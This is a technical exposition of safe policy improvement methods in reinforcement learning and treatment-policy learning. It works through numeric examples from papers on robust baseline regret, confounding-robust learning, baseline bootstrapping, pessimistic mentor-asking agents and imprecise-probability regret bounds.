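A learner can guard against large losses without always choosing the default. It can look for changes that improve an existing policy under every candidate model, risk a small loss to find out what an action is worth, or ask a person when it is unsure. It can also keep learning which worst cases are still possible. These approaches need something that a plain worst-case rule doesn't, such as a good baseline, a trial the learner can stop, or a reliable expert.

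### Comparing policies under the same model

Companies and hospitals usually already have a policy, the baseline, and want to replace it only with a better one. A common test accepts a new policy if its lowest possible return is at least as high as the baseline's highest possible return. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test can reject a policy that is sure to be better. In their example, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in a part of the task that has no uncertainty. In the uncertain part, both policies do the same thing, so they either both gain 10 or both lose 10.

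| | Uncertain part gains 10 | Uncertain part loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The test compares −9 with 10 and keeps the baseline. The baseline would fail this test even against itself, because −10 is less than 10.

Petrik and colleagues instead choose the policy π with the highest value of

min over P of [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)],

where J is the expected return, π₀ is the baseline and P ranges over the candidate models. Both returns now come from the same model, so the uncertain 10 cancels and the new policy is better by 1 in every case. The baseline always scores zero. The best policy by this measure therefore can't be worse than the baseline, provided the true model is one of the candidates.

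Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee an improvement, like the coin toss between two actions in the previous section.

The main drawback is the computation required, since Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for rectangular uncertainty. Their approximate algorithm treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exact. The baseline's return is then a constant, and the problem reduces to ordinary robust planning, which is fast. In a simulation of energy trading with a battery, this algorithm gave the best results in most cases, though the averages covered only five runs.

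This comparison cancels only the uncertainty both policies share. In the running example, the default's value is certain, so no uncertainty cancels and the learner keeps the default.

### Hidden factors in medical records

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses the same kind of comparison to learn treatment policies from medical records. Doctors may have chosen treatments for reasons the records don't contain, which can make a harmful treatment look useful. For example, an observational study of hormone replacement therapy suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but investigators in a parallel clinical trial had to stop the treatment early because patients who received it had more heart disease.

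The method requires a limit Γ on how much hidden factors could have changed the odds that a patient received a treatment. At Γ = 1, hidden factors had no effect. Suppose half the patients received a drug, so the recorded odds are even. At Γ = 2, a patient's true chance of receiving it was between one third and two thirds. The method weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they got, so each weight lies between 1.5 and 3.

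Now suppose 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 50% without it. The worst case for the drug gives treated patients who recovered a weight of 1.5 and the other treated patients a weight of 3. The recovery rate with the drug is then

(0.7 × 1.5)/(0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3) = 54%.

The other bounds follow in the same way.

| Γ | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Advantage of the drug, in percentage points |
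|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 1.5 | 61% to 78% | 40% to 60% | 1 to 38 |
| 2 | 54% to 82% | 33% to 67% | −13 to 49 |

If the baseline is to withhold the drug, the learner prescribes it at Γ = 1.5 but not at Γ = 2.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n patients. The proof assumes that the true weights lie within the limits, which no one can confirm from the records. A designer who sets Γ too low risks harming patients, but setting it too high may mean the policy never changes the treatment.

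*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that, if the policy can take any form, an optimal rule of this kind keeps the baseline for every patient whose effect interval contains zero. Patients whose intervals lie entirely above zero can still get the new treatment. But if every interval contains zero, everyone stays on the baseline.

Tighter bounds can change some of these decisions. At Γ = 1.6, the calculation above gives the drug an advantage as low as −2 points. However, the true weights must average 2 in each group, because half the patients received each option. Adding this condition raises the lowest advantage to about 2 points, so the learner prescribes the drug. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops sharper bounds and extends them to improvement over a baseline. It reports that only its method remained robust in its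 simulations as hidden factors became stronger.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents an algorithm that checks, for each action in each state, whether there is enough data to depart from the baseline policy. If the dataset contains the action fewer than N times in that state, the new policy takes it with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

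Suppose the baseline chooses A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only C has too few records. If B has a higher estimate than A, the new policy chooses B 80% of the time and still chooses C 20%. A variant of the algorithm can choose C less often than the baseline, but never more. It lacks the original's proof of safety, yet it was even safer in the experiments.

For the original algorithm, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

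[4V/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) log(2SA × 2^S/δ)] − estimated improvement,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and V is a bound on the size of any return. This guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. For a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 330,000. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, a 2019 follow-up, used a threshold of 10.

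The evidence for using these methods in practice therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 random datasets per setting and report better results than competing algorithms, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The robust planners in the comparison failed their required safety test every time, so in practice they would never have replaced the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of the constraint improved both safety and average performance.

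Copying the baseline can't reveal a good action that the baseline never takes. The data contains no examples of that action, so the new policy copies the baseline's probability of zero.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic instead of counts. The critic f looks for values that make the new policy π seem worse than the recorded behaviour. It minimises

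average of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β × Bellman error,

where a is the recorded action, f(s, π) is the average value of the actions π would take, and the Bellman error measures how badly f fits the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy maximises the first term. Since both values in the brackets come from the same critic, an error that raises every action in a state equally cancels out.

A policy that copies the recorded behaviour scores zero under every critic, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true value function is among the possible critics, this score can't overstate the real improvement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the learned policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour for every β ≥ 0. Their proof does not account for sampling error.

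At β = 0, the critic does not use the rewards and the method resembles imitation. A designer can start there and raise β gradually, testing each policy. On one benchmark task, the learned policy beat the recorded behaviour for every tested β from 0.01 to 10. A similar method that maximises the worst-case return itself did so only within a narrow range. But a guarantee to do no worse than the recorded behaviour offers little protection if the people who produced the records routinely made a harmful choice.

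### Paying for a trial

A learner can also accept a small, known loss to find out what an action is worth. Suppose an action is worth either −2 in every round or 6 in every round, with equal probability, and the default is worth 0. One trial reveals the value, and ten rounds remain.

| Plan | Total if the action is worth 6 | Total if it is worth −2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
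| Always act | 60 | −20 | 20 |
| Try once, then choose | 60 | −2 | 29 |

The trial's expected total is 9 higher than that of always acting, because in half the cases it avoids nine further losses of 2. The trial is worthwhile even if the action is probably bad, since its expected total is positive whenever the chance that the action is good exceeds 1 in 31. Always acting requires a chance above 1 in 4.

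Maximin still rejects the trial because it could lose 2. A designer can instead set a loss budget, exclude every plan that could lose more, and choose the remaining plan with the highest expected total. With a budget of 2, the learner tries the action once. The budget should cover all trials together, because a learner with a separate budget of 2 for each trial could lose 20 by testing ten such actions.

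A trial helps much less if its result is noisy. Suppose normal noise with a standard deviation of 8 is added to each payoff, and the learner decides after one round whether to continue for the other nine. The learner can now mistake a good action for a bad one, or the reverse. The best rule is to stop only if the first payoff is below about −6.8. This gives an expected total of about 21, barely above the 20 from always acting. A bad action will usually pass the test. More trials would help, but each could also lose money.

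Questions about rewards, like those in Regan and Boutilier's experiments, can provide information without this risk if the answers are reliable.

### Asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers trust. The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them as it observes more. Starting with the most probable model, it adds models to a set until their combined probability exceeds β, then plans for the worst model in the set. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, the set contains two of them at β = 0.8, three at β = 0.95 and all four at β = 0.99.

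Before each action, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities. It calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world, and asks for help if the amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible value.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

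Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the set of possible models includes one that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Experience can't refute this model while the event has not happened. As long as the model stays among those the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks something else, or asks the mentor if every action has a value of zero. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

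1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999.

The theorem covers disasters the designers failed to imagine, provided the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. But the same reasoning applies to beneficial events, so an agent this pessimistic would probably not be the first to try a useful new treatment unless the mentor chose it. The theorem also doesn't prevent the mentor from causing a disaster.

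When every action has a worst-case value of zero, the worst-case rule gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another. If the mentor is also unavailable, the agent has no good option. A designer could tell it to stop and wait, but stopping is not always safe. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some positive amount, which ensures that such ties occur only finitely often. That doesn't help an agent that faces a tie while the mentor is away.

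Asking can also be burdensome, and the agent's rule doesn't account for that burden. The agent can ask many questions even if its probability of asking falls to zero. If the probability fell as 1/√t, for example, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and their full method requires too much computation except with very simple sets of models.

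If asking for advice reduces a learner's reward, the learner can compare that reduction with the loss the advice might prevent. In the ten-round example, an expert who reveals the action's value in advance prevents a loss of 2 half the time, so the advice is worth 1. If a bad first trial lost 200 instead, the learner would no longer try the action without advice. The advice would then be worth 30, because it would let the learner act only when the action is good.

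### Learning with sets of probability distributions

The worst-case learners in the previous section started with one wide interval and never narrowed it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study a learner that starts with several possible worst cases and learns which apply. Each model in their framework assigns every action an imprecise belief, a convex set of probability distributions over what the learner might observe. In each round, the environment may pick any distribution from the set and may react to the learner's earlier choices. A household robot's model, for example, could describe the movement of objects with exact probabilities and the behaviour of people with a wide set.

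A model M is true if the environment always stays within its sets. If g(M) is the highest average reward that some action guarantees under M, the regret over T rounds is

T × g(M) − expected total reward,

taken for the worst environment that M allows. This benchmark is weaker than the one in ordinary regret. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some robust MDPs, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

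A learner with low regret against every true model can still do well in a benign environment. Suppose the default action always gives a reward of 0.5. Under the first model, an alternative action gives at least 0.2 on average, and under the second it gives at least 0.7. If the alternative actually gives 0.8, both models are true. Always choosing the default then has no regret against the first model but a regret of 0.2 per round against the second, or 200 over 1,000 rounds. To keep its regret low, the learner has to discover that the alternative is better. If the alternative actually gives 0.3, only the first model is true, and the learner needs to average only about 0.5 per round.

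A maximin learner given only a reward range of 0.2 to 1 for the action would keep the default in both cases. The difference comes from including the second model as a separate possibility. If the designer leaves that model out, a learner that always chooses the default has zero regret, even though it is paralysed whenever the action's reward is 0.8. Even with both models, the guarantee extends only to 0.7, not the full 0.8.

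Appel and Kosoy's algorithm predicts what each action will produce by using an imaginary betting market in which every model has a bettor. If the market's predictions keep conflicting with a true model, that model's bettor makes a steady profit. The rules keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so this can't continue and the predictions must improve. Another bettor profits when the predictions overestimate rewards, so the overestimates can't last either. The algorithm then randomises over actions to keep its expected regret low against models that fit the predictions closely. It tolerates more regret against other models because its actions will help to rule them out.

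For robust MDPs with a fixed number of states, actions and steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows roughly as √T over T episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). To halve the bound on average regret, the learner therefore needs about four times as many episodes, not eight times as many. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar rate.

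Low regret also doesn't make each trial safe. The learner may incur large losses early, as long as they are small relative to the total over many rounds. The result for robust MDPs assumes every episode starts afresh, so it doesn't cover damage that carries over into later episodes.

### Adjusting the level of caution

Most of these methods have a setting that controls how cautious they are, and a designer can use evidence to choose it. Kallus and Zhou suggest estimating Γ by leaving a measured variable, such as age, out of the analysis and checking how much the odds of treatment change. If the odds change by a factor of 1.3, the designer might assume that any hidden variable has at most a similar effect. In the earlier example, the learner would then prescribe the drug.

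They also allow a budget that limits the average change in the weights, for cases where hidden factors strongly affect only some patients. In the example, suppose Γ stays at 2, but the average change can be at most 30% of the largest change Γ allows. The drug's lowest possible advantage rises from −13 to about 2.5 percentage points, so the learner prescribes it. The records can't confirm either limit, so both still depend on judgement.

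When later results reveal the true values, a designer can check the intervals against them. Suppose a learner's intervals all extend 4 on either side of the estimate. If 95 of 100 past values fell within 1.5 of the estimate, the intervals were too wide. Narrowing them to 1.5 on either side would give an action with an estimate of 2 an interval of [0.5, 3.5] instead of [−2, 6], so even a maximin learner would act. But a record of familiar actions is weak evidence about the errors for a new kind of action. Because of the optimizer's curse, a designer should also check the intervals of the chosen actions separately.

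Caution can also depend on whether the learner can undo its choice. Suppose two actions are each worth −2 or 6 per round for ten rounds, but the learner can stop only the first one early. Both have the same interval for one round, but the first loses at most 2 if the learner stops after one bad round, while the second can lose 20. A learner with a loss budget of 5 can therefore try the first action but not the second.

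The learner may be wrong about what it can undo. If there is a 10% chance that it can't stop the first action, the expected total falls only from 29 to 28.1, but there is a 5% chance of losing 20, which exceeds the budget. Before starting the trial, a learner with a strict limit should therefore confirm that it can stop.
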